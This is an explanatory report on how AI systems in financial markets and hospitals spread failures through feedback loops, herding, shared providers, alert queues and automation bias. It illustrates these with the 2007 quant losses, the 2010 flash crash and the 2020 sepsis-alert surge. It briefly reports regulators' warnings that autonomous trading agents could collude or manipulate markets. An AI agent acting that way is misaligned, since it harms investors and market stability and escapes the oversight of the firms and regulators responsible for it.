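# Deploying AI in financial markets and hospitals: how failures spread, and how to test, monitor and plan for them

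## What coupling is, and why a model that works can still cause harm

Banks, fund managers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to make estimates, such as which borrowers will repay or which patients will get worse overnight, and increasingly to act on them. Developers usually judge such a model on its own, by comparing its outputs with what later happened, and a model that does well meets its specification. In use, however, people, firms and other machines respond to its outputs, and some of the harm comes from those responses, even when the model has made no error.

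A coupled system is one whose parts react to changes in one another. A cascade is a failure that causes further failures in connected parts. In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its own later input. Markets and hospitals had all three long before AI, and most of the theory comes from the study of industrial accidents.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* sorts technologies along two dimensions, interactive complexity and coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators may not be able to see. A tightly coupled system has little slack or time between a fault in one part and its effect on the next.

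In Perrow's introductory example, someone has a job interview, the coffee pot cracks, and in the rush they lock their keys inside the flat. The spare key is with a friend, the neighbour's car has broken down, and a bus dispute has filled every taxi. Each mishap is trivial and has a backup, but the backups fail together, partly because the dispute leaves the person without either buses or taxis. Perrow calls this a system accident. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that it differs from an ordinary component failure because the designers had not anticipated how the failures would interact. Such accidents are "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they can still be rare.

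Complexity and coupling vary independently. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, the combination in which Perrow expects system accidents.

A stock exchange, like a nuclear plant, is complex and tightly coupled. Thousands of participants place orders in response to prices that those same orders move, and no participant knows what the others hold. Trading programs respond in fractions of a second, so a fault can spread before anyone understands it, as happened in the US "flash crash" of May 2010. Exchanges loosen the coupling somewhat with circuit breakers, rules that pause trading in a security or a whole market after prices move by a set amount.

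A hospital ward is about as complex, with patients who have several illnesses at once, drugs that interact, and staff who change every shift, but its coupling is mostly looser. A nurse who doubts a blood-pressure reading can take it again, and a late test result often causes an hour's delay and no other harm. Some situations are tightly coupled, such as a cardiac arrest or a night shift with one nurse for many patients. Software can also tighten coupling that used to be loose. When a hospital-wide records system fails, every ward loses it in the same minute. These placements are judgements, since there is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, but they show that a deployment can change how complex or tightly coupled a workplace is.

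### The objection from high-reliability organisations

Perrow thought organisations whose systems were both complex and tightly coupled faced a dilemma they could not resolve. Tight coupling requires central authority and strict obedience to procedure, because there is no time to improvise. But complexity requires leaving decisions to the people on the spot, since only they can work out what is going wrong.

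Starting in the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to manage both. US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres ran for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers credited habits such as training constantly, reporting small errors, and letting whoever knows most make the decisions in an emergency, whatever their rank. Such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note from the US health-care quality agency, reports that the health-care literature cites their example more often than Perrow's theory.

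The systems engineer Nancy Leveson raises a further objection. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), she analyses the same features of accidents as Perrow but is more confident that people can design for them. She also distinguishes reliability from safety. A system can hurt someone even when every component meets its specification, so making each component more reliable is not enough to make the system safe.

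Neither side has strong evidence. The high-reliability researchers studied organisations with good records, so their work can't establish how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a long period without accidents can always be put down to luck. In 1993 Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the safety record of US nuclear weapons and found enough close calls to side mostly with Perrow. But Perrow accepted that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. This is a large concession, because it means that coupling is partly a design choice.

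The dispute matters for testing because, if Perrow is right, no list of tests will cover interactions that nobody foresaw, and some of the effort should go into slack. One source of slack is a fallback, the way staff do the work when the AI system is off. Another is a kill switch, a control that stops one system, or one firm's systems, from acting. But safeguards can interact with other parts too. Perrow argues that the usual precautions add complexity and can create new kinds of accident; at Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. A kill switch therefore needs its own test, including a check on what happens to half-finished trades when someone uses it.

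If the high-reliability researchers are right, rehearsing for failures is worthwhile. A stress test is a calculation or exercise used to check whether an organisation or system would survive a stated severe shock. A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the events that could cause it. This probably addresses Perrow's worry better, because nobody has to name the shock first. On either view, testing the model alone is not enough.

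### Two invented examples

The first example is a hospital with 400 inpatients and an alert for deteriorating patients. The model uses pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and similar data, and fires about 20 times a day. Suppose five patients deteriorate seriously on a typical day and the alert flags four of them. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model flags, is then 4/5, or 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of the model's flags that are real cases, is 4/20, or 20%. The other 16 alerts send a nurse to someone who was not about to get worse. All these numbers are illustrative.

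The second is a fund manager's portfolio agent. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal without a human approving every step. This one manages £100 million of shares and sells when its measured risk passes £2 million. Measured risk is the portfolio's value multiplied by twice its recent daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move). At a volatility of 0.8%, measured risk is £1.6 million and the agent does nothing. If volatility rises to 1.25%, measured risk becomes £2.5 million, and the agent must sell £20 million of shares, cutting the portfolio to £80 million, to get back to the limit. These numbers are illustrative too.

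### Three kinds of failure

In the simplest case, the model is wrong. The alert misses a patient because the laboratory has changed its units, or the agent underestimates volatility. The cause is often drift, which is a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the outcome it predicts.

In a bad reaction, the model is right but people or machines respond to it in a harmful way. If each of the 20 daily alerts takes a nurse 15 minutes (an illustrative figure), the hospital spends five nurse-hours a day answering them, and those hours are taken from patients who had no alert. Because 16 of every 20 alerts are false, nurses may also start to ignore the real ones. In the market, the agent may measure its risk correctly and sell £20 million on a quiet afternoon. Other firms' programs detect a large seller and withdraw their offers to buy, so the agent's sale triggers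 a price fall while it is still selling.

Decisions that are each sensible can combine to cause harm. Suppose that 50 funds of the same size use the same limit, and when they pass it, each prudently sells £20 million. The market could easily have absorbed one fund's sales, but together the funds sell £1 billion. Prices fall, measured volatility rises, and the funds pass their limits again. The amplification factor measures the strength of this loop. It is the further price fall caused by the sales that an initial fall of one unit triggers. Similarly, if every hospital in a region uses a similar alert, a bad winter evening may bring a rush of justified requests for the same few intensive-care beds.

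Three terms for how such combinations arise are easy to confuse. Herding is many participants taking the same action at about the same time, for whatever reason. Funds with different models can herd in response to the same news. Monoculture is wide reliance on the same or similar models, data or providers, which makes herding more likely. A common dependency is a supplier, model or service whose failure affects many users at once. Such a failure can stop 50 funds from trading on the same morning even if no two would have made the same trade.

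UK authorities are concerned that AI models could cause harm in combination. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has warned that trading models could interact in ways that are hard to predict and could crowd into the same trades, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. By April 2026 the Bank was running scenarios and simulations with herding as a focus, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). These warnings and test plans do not document a crash caused by AI agents.

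### Why accuracy on past data detects only a wrong model

A test on past data takes N old cases, each with inputs x and a recorded outcome y. It runs the model f on the inputs and averages the error:

average error = (1/N) × Σ error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Every y in this sum was fixed before the test began, so f(x) didn't send a nurse to a bed or move a price. A bad reaction to a prediction therefore adds nothing to the average, even if it would do serious damage on a real ward. The alert scores 80% sensitivity on last year's records whether or not the night shift has a nurse free to respond. The formula also contains only one model, so the portfolio agent's volatility forecasts get the same score whether one fund uses them or 50 do, even though the number of funds determines whether the sales are harmless.

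The test measures a model's errors only incompletely, because drift can make last year's cases a poor guide to next year's. A silent trial, which runs the model on live data without showing its output to the people who would act on it, can also expose a changed laboratory unit or a broken data feed. But because nobody reacts to the output, a silent trial, like the test, cannot reveal bad reactions or harmful combinations.

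Some firms have reached a similar view for a different reason. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at discussions the Bank held in late 2025 said that tracing how a model turns inputs into outputs no longer works well for complex AI. They wanted more weight on testing and monitoring the outcomes of the broader system. Such testing and monitoring would catch many bad reactions inside a firm, but a firm that tests only its own system will still miss what 49 other firms do at the same moment.

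### How far each sector has gone

The main survey of AI use in UK finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October 2026. Of 196 responding firms, 86% used AI, compared with 75% of 118 respondents in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Reported AI systems are concentrated in large firms, with the top ten respondents accounting for 43% of all systems and 62% of those that matter most to the business, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

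The figures on agents need more care, because published accounts describe them differently. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, writes that 80% of survey respondents had deployed agents, which a reader could take as a share of all 196. Legal 500 and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) both tie the figure to the 105 firms that completed the full survey, which makes about 84 firms. DIGIT also gives the breakdown by autonomy:

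| What the agents may do | Share of firms reporting it |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. DIGIT does not specify whether the lower rows are shares of all 105 firms or only of those with agents, but the 2% is about two firms either way.

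That 2% is a poor guide to coupling, though headlines have favoured it. The invented portfolio agent sells when a number passes a limit, so it could fall in the 46% row, and 50 such agents can push a market down even if none has broad autonomy. The more reassuring figure is that at most 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *Financial Times*. Conventional trading algorithms, which have run for decades, are separate from AI agents, so a low count of agents does not mean that people place most orders by hand.

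Financial firms' reliance on common providers is more advanced than their use of autonomous AI. The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, and Lewis Silkin puts the share of the three largest suppliers of model access at 54%. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) links the growth of AI agents to deeper connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

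Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reported that 30% used AI agents in their operations, including for some trading-related work, and another 25% were running pilots. Worldwide, 81% of the firms in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) were adopting AI at some level, and 40% described their adoption as advanced.

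The closest equivalent for hospitals is the American Hospital Association's survey of information technology, which covers a far larger share of its sector than the UK finance survey. A 2025 analysis by the US government's health-technology office found that 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predicting the course of inpatients' illness was among the most common uses, so the invented alert is an ordinary product. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in the journal *Health Affairs* and found that 79% of the hospitals with predictive models got them from the supplier of their records system, a shared dependency much like banks' reliance on cloud providers. Only 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, so many had not yet run even the test that detects a wrong model. These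 figures are two to three years old and cover predictive models, so they don't provide a count of hospital AI agents to compare with the UK finance figures.

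## How automated decisions spread losses through financial markets

The 50 invented funds that sold £1 billion of shares were obeying limits that protected their own investors. Real funds, banks and brokers have similar limits. Some cap measured risk, as the portfolio agent's limit does, and others cap losses or borrowing against a portfolio. Under any of these limits, a fall in price can force the holder to sell, whatever the holder thinks the shares are worth.

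### The price loop

Suppose share prices fall 2% after bad news. Some investors breach their risk limits and have to sell, within hours if people make the decisions and within seconds if programs do. Buyers will take that many shares at short notice only at a lower price, so prices fall again and trigger more sales.

Call the first shock s and the amplification factor g. The first round of forced sales lowers the price by a further g × s, the next round lowers it by g × g × s, and so on:

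total fall = s + gs + g²s + g³s + …

Everything after the first term is g times the whole series. So total fall = s + g × total fall, which rearranges to

total fall = s / (1 − g)

provided that g is less than 1. If g is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit.

The ratio g is the sales that a 1% fall triggers divided by the sales needed to move the price 1%. If each 1% fall triggers $6bn of sales, and $10bn of sales moves the price 1%, then g is 0.6 and a 2% shock becomes a total fall of 2% / (1 − 0.6) = 5%. If each 1% fall triggers $9bn of sales, g is 0.9 and the same shock becomes a 20% fall. In this example, a 50% increase in the sales triggered by each 1% fall quadruples the total fall. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table.

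| Total fall after | g = 0.6 | g = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the first shock | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 round of forced sales | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 2 rounds | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 4 rounds | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| 10 rounds | 5.0% | 13.7% |
| all rounds | 5.0% | 20.0% |

After one round, the two markets look so similar that someone watching only prices would struggle to tell which one they were in. Speed is not in the formula, but it determines how long anyone has to intervene before the tenth round.

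The sales of different funds add up, and so do their contributions to g. If 50 identical funds together produce a g of 0.6, each contributes 0.012. One such fund trading alone would turn a 2% shock into a fall of 2.02%. To estimate the combined g, a fund's manager would need to know the other 49 funds' limits, which are normally confidential.

The crash of October 1987, when US shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day, involved a loop of this kind. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites estimates that investors then had $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling by formula as the market fell.

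### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out patient investors, some of whom buy when prices drop well below what they think shares are worth. Their purchases offset part of the forced selling. If these investors bought $2bn of shares for each 1% fall in the example, net sales would be $4bn, g would be 0.4, and the 2% shock would end as a 3.3% fall. But they need cash and time to decide, and many will wait if prices are dropping for no visible reason.

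The formula also treats g as constant. In practice, a 1% fall may breach hardly any limits and a 3% fall many, while funds that have already sold have less left to sell. Price impact varies too. Studies of large orders commonly find that an order four times as big moves the price only about twice as far, so each extra dollar of selling moves the price less. But dealers tend to offer to trade less in volatile markets, and then a given sale moves the price further.

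Kohli, an independent researcher, built both effects into a simulation of AI agents that manage money for ordinary investors. The selling was self-limiting and did not become explosive even when the agents held 15% of the market. Kohli also tried harsher assumptions, in which impact rose linearly with sales and every portfolio had an automatic risk rule. The estimate of g still reached only 0.06, which would turn a 2% shock into 2.13%. His index for forecasting extreme losses worked just as well without g.

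If real markets resemble this simulation, the size of the first wave of sales matters more than the rounds that follow. However, I would not rely on the 0.06 figure.

The preprint models clients of advice apps. It leaves out hedge funds that trade with borrowed money, whose forced sales can be much larger. An average of g over thousands of mostly calm days is also a poor guide to its value on the worst day.

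### Why similar traders make bigger waves

The size of the first wave depends on how alike the traders are. Suppose N agents each place a daily order, positive for buying and negative for selling, that varies with standard deviation σ. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. The variance of the summed orders has a term σ² for each agent and a term ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

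variance of summed orders = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Dividing by N² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average order:

σ × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

When 100 agents place unrelated orders, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average order is 0.10σ, where σ is the standard deviation of each agent's order. If the correlation between orders is 0.3, it is 0.55σ. With an illustrative σ of £1 million, the standard deviation of the combined order rises from £10 million to £55 million, although no single agent trades more than before.

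Adding agents does not solve the problem when they are correlated. With 10,000 uncorrelated agents, the standard deviation of the average drops to 0.01σ, but with a correlation of 0.3 it stays at 0.55σ. The effective number of independent decision-makers is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between them, so 100 agents with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

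Monoculture matters because it raises ρ. Kohli estimates that clients following AI investment advice built on today's consumer chatbots would together behave like 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there were. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and research that Kohli cites suggests that about half of the variation in a model's trading views is common to all the leading models. Because of that overlap, spreading clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors only to 3.5. The estimate of 2.0 assumes that 40% of the variation in advice comes from each client's own circumstances. If that share were 90%, the top of the range Kohli tests, the estimate would rise to about 12.

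Market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation did not increase when more agents used the same model. Agents that prefer the same shares buy those and sell others, so they crowd into particular shares while the index hardly moves. Automatic risk rules caused the market-wide selling by cutting all holdings at once. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately produced between 1.47 and 1.90 times as much extreme selling as a conventional automated adviser that gave identical advice but reviewed each client monthly. These ratios are imprecise; at one level of adoption, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

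For the 50 invented funds, this suggests that the shared limit is more dangerous than a shared forecasting model, at least while the model works. A shared model matters more when it goes wrong. When Kohli fed false bad news to a provider serving 80% of the agents, prices fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider served 10%.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several large US hedge funds that used statistical rules to pick shares suffered losses unprecedented in their histories, although the stock market as a whole ended the week slightly higher.

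The funds kept their holdings secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a simple test strategy as a substitute in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. The strategy bought the previous day's losing shares and bet against the previous day's winners. Its daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52% in 2006. In one week of August 2007, it lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday.

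Borrowing magnified those losses. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and Khandani and Lo argue that funds borrowed more to keep their profits up. A fund following the strategy with positions worth eight times its capital would have lost about a quarter of that capital in three days. A manager who cut positions on the Thursday, as a prudent risk limit might require, would also have missed much of the rebound.

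Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to the rapid sale of at least one large portfolio, probably to raise cash or reduce borrowing. The sale pushed down shares that similar funds owned, and buying back the shares it had bet against pushed those up. Rival funds lost on both sets of shares, and as they closed their own positions, they moved prices further in the same directions. Friday's rebound fits this account, since a real change in the companies' prospects would not have reversed in a day. The evidence is circumstantial, because they worked from market data without seeing the funds' books and could not identify the first seller.

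### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account of the flash crash is the September 2010 report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Share prices were already falling that day amid worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect an existing holding of shares. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index.

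The manager set an algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This created a feedback loop, because the algorithm sold faster whenever others traded more. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold little overnight, bought some of the contracts. Few traders wanted to keep what they bought, and the firms soon began selling contracts back and forth to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

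The E-mini fell more than 5% in under five minutes, and the value of waiting offers to buy dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

A five-second trading pause ended the fall in the futures, but the disorder in individual shares continued. Many firms had paused their own trading systems when prices moved abnormally, which left fewer buyers in the market. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

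*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, examines the trading records account by account and concludes that high-frequency trading firms did not cause the crash. The firms did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. They had never been willing to hold large positions, so they could not absorb the selling.

Accounts differ on how much the fund manager's order was to blame. The exchange's operator objected that the order made up less than a tenth of trading while it ran. US authorities later said that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had added to the imbalance by placing large orders he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

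Neither episode involved modern AI. The funds of 2007 ranked shares by statistical formulas, and the selling algorithm of 2010 followed a simple rule. The programs also appear to have worked as designed, unlike the faulty software that nearly bankrupted the broker Knight Capital in 2012. Similar holdings or triggers, few willing buyers and sales too fast for people to assess could also spread losses in a market with AI agents, because an agent that sells when it reaches a limit places the same order as an older program would. But the size of the losses in these episodes is not a guide to the losses AI agents might cause, and neither episode is evidence of how agents that interpret news for themselves would respond to a crash.

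### How large is the danger now?

Forced selling is still a problem even without AI. According to market intelligence cited in the Bank of England's November 2026 report, hedge funds cutting positions funded with borrowed money contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, and so to a fall in the bonds' prices. The effect on other markets was limited. There is disagreement about how much AI adds to this risk, and how soon.

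In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) rank the features of AI that could worsen financial crises. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems comes first, dependence on a few providers second, the use of similar models third and speed fifth. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the report acknowledges that the uses of AI that attract the most attention may not be the most likely to cause a crisis.

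Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has the most developed theory of how AI could worsen financial crises. He and colleagues showed in 2004 that prices become more volatile when every firm follows the same kind of risk limit. More recently, he and Andreas Uthemann modelled investors who are all deciding whether to stay in a market or get out. In the model, each investor gains by leaving before the rest, so AI systems that draw on the same data and act faster make a crisis quicker and more severe. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and the model cannot establish how closely today's investors match them.

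Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In October 2025, he had told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). His later warning is compatible with that statement because it concerns what agents could do.

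Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning on 16 November 2026. His concerns included herd-like trading, collusion, market manipulation and faster bank runs, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The report also cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Their worries were cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a slump in those companies' earnings, so the figure is weak evidence about trading. The Bank of England's July 2026 warning about correlated positions and borrowing, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), also concerned people's bets on AI shares rather than automated trading.

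Many practitioners think autonomous trading is a long way off. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them employed for a while. They know the work well, but they also have a personal interest in believing this. Sarah Breeden, who warns about crowding, also says that investors mostly use AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of autonomous agents could rise quickly, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

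Estimates of current use differ partly because people count different things. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, repeats an estimate that trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share trading in the US and other major markets. Figures that high usually include all algorithmic trading, most of which doesn't involve autonomous agents. Surveys of firms can also miss private individuals. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes building an autonomous trading system with an AI coding tool, and argues that regulators are watching the banks while thousands of amateurs build similar systems. His examples come from prediction markets, which are tiny compared with stock markets.

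A more fundamental objection is that AI might make investors less alike. Human investors already herd, and an AI system that weighs a client's circumstances and a wider range of information could reduce ρ. Some experimental evidence supports this. The language models that Anand and colleagues tested as simulated investors behaved less uniformly than simpler learning programs. But varied opinions would not prevent the loop if agents still had to sell at the same limit.

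The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions remained limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee also warned that agents could amplify volatility and shortages of ready cash even when each one worked as intended, and it called for safeguards to keep pace with the authority that firms give them. Its judgement about present use seems right on the available evidence. Such limited use restricts how much AI agents can add to a crash today, but the older programs and shared risk limits that drove the falls of 2007 and 2010 are still in use.

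## How clinical AI disturbs the work around it

When clinical AI causes harm beyond its own errors, the harm spreads mostly through people, whereas in financial markets one fund's sale can affect every other holder within seconds through the share price. Hospital staff have limited time to answer alerts. They also adjust what they check to the tools they use, and may lose some skills as a result. In the United States, the effects also spread through money, because hospitals and insurers now use AI on opposite sides of the same bills.

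### The queue for the response team

Nurses at the hypothetical hospital spent a total of five hours a day answering 20 alerts. If the alerts go to a team that is already busy, the added waiting time can total far more than five hours.

Suppose a single response team covers the hospital day and night. Its visits average half an hour, so it can make at most 48 a day. Calls from nurses and the alert together average 38.4 a day, which keeps the team busy 80% of the time. Queueing theory calls this share ρ, which is unrelated to the correlation ρ between traders.

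Let L be the average number of patients who are waiting or with the team. A new patient finds L others ahead on average, so the wait is L visits long, and the patient's own visit brings the total to L + 1. By a rule known as Little's law, the average number present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each patient spends in the system. An average of ρ new patients arrive during one visit, so L = ρ(L + 1), which rearranges to L = ρ/(1 − ρ). Therefore

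mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × length of a visit

At 80% the mean wait is 0.8/0.2 × 0.5 hours, or 2 hours. The table shows what happens as the alert sends the team more patients. All the figures are illustrative.

| Extra alerts a day | Share of time the team is busy | Mean wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 2.0 hours |
| 3 | 86% | 3.1 hours |
| 5 | 90% | 4.7 hours |
| 7 | 95% | 8.7 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 39.5 hours |

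Seven extra alerts increase calls by 18% and more than quadruple the wait. With ten extra alerts, the team has more work than it has time for, and the queue keeps growing.

A hospital could easily add seven alerts by choosing a lower threshold. The hypothetical alert misses one of the five patients who deteriorate each day, and a lower threshold might catch that patient but would also raise some false alarms. Sensitivity would rise from 80% to 100%, but each added alert, whether accurate or false, would lengthen the queue by the same amount, and all five patients would then wait nearly nine hours.

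The formula behind the nine-hour figure simplifies how a real team works, so the figure is not a forecast. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and that visits vary widely in length. If every visit took exactly 30 minutes, the waits would halve. It also assumes that the team sees patients in order of arrival. A real team sees the sickest first, which protects them but leaves the average wait unchanged if urgent and routine visits take equally long. At 95%, the queue would also take weeks to reach its average, and by then staff would have called for help or cut visits short.

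The formula is too optimistic because it ignores that real alerts come in bunches. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that 13.6% of a sepsis model's predictions in the first two hours of a hospital stay were high enough to set off an alert, compared with 1.7–2.9% later. A busy evening of admissions would therefore send the team a cluster of calls. The model also produced six false alerts for every true one.

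Adding a second team to handle the same 45.4 calls a day cuts the average wait in this model from 8.7 hours to about 9 minutes. Each team would then be idle for more than half the day, and a manager looking for savings could mistake this spare capacity for waste.

### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

The best-documented surge in alerts came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alerts came from a widely used model made by Epic, which supplies hospital records systems. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned surgery. But alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and reached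 1,504 a day by the fifth week.

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson and colleagues discussed the episode as a case of dataset shift, a form of drift in which the patients no longer resemble those the model learned from.

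Drift may be only part of the explanation, because the patients who stayed in hospital were sicker than usual and even a perfect model would have flagged more of them. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. In the invented hospital, a 43% rise in calls would increase the share of time the team is busy from 60% to 86%, and the mean wait from 45 minutes to 3 hours. A team that was already busy 80% of the time could not keep up with the calls.

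The study is good evidence that the alert load can jump within weeks. It counted alerts and did not track what happened to patients, so it does not show how much harm the jump did.

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias, or over-reliance, is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers usually measure it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

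Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in AI advice affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning in a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, these physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according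 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Over-reliance may not account for all 14 points. The comparison group had correct advice, which probably raised its scores, and no group worked without AI. Some physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone. The trial also had no untrained group. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, that the trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the effect in these physicians, but cannot show whether training reduced it.

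A Spanish experiment accounted better for the mistakes that doctors make anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions for every consultation but displayed them only in a random selection. When the assistant was wrong, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations where they could see its suggestion and 38.8% where they could not, so most of the apparent obedience to the AI was ordinary error. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real effect.

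Across all the consultations, the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

In a study by Taib and colleagues in *Radiology* (2026), ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at those images slightly less. But when the tool marked something harmless, their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions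 influence reader performance on mammography*.

If nurses behave in the same way, the hypothetical alert endangers the one patient in five it misses, because nurses may check that patient less often when no alert comes.

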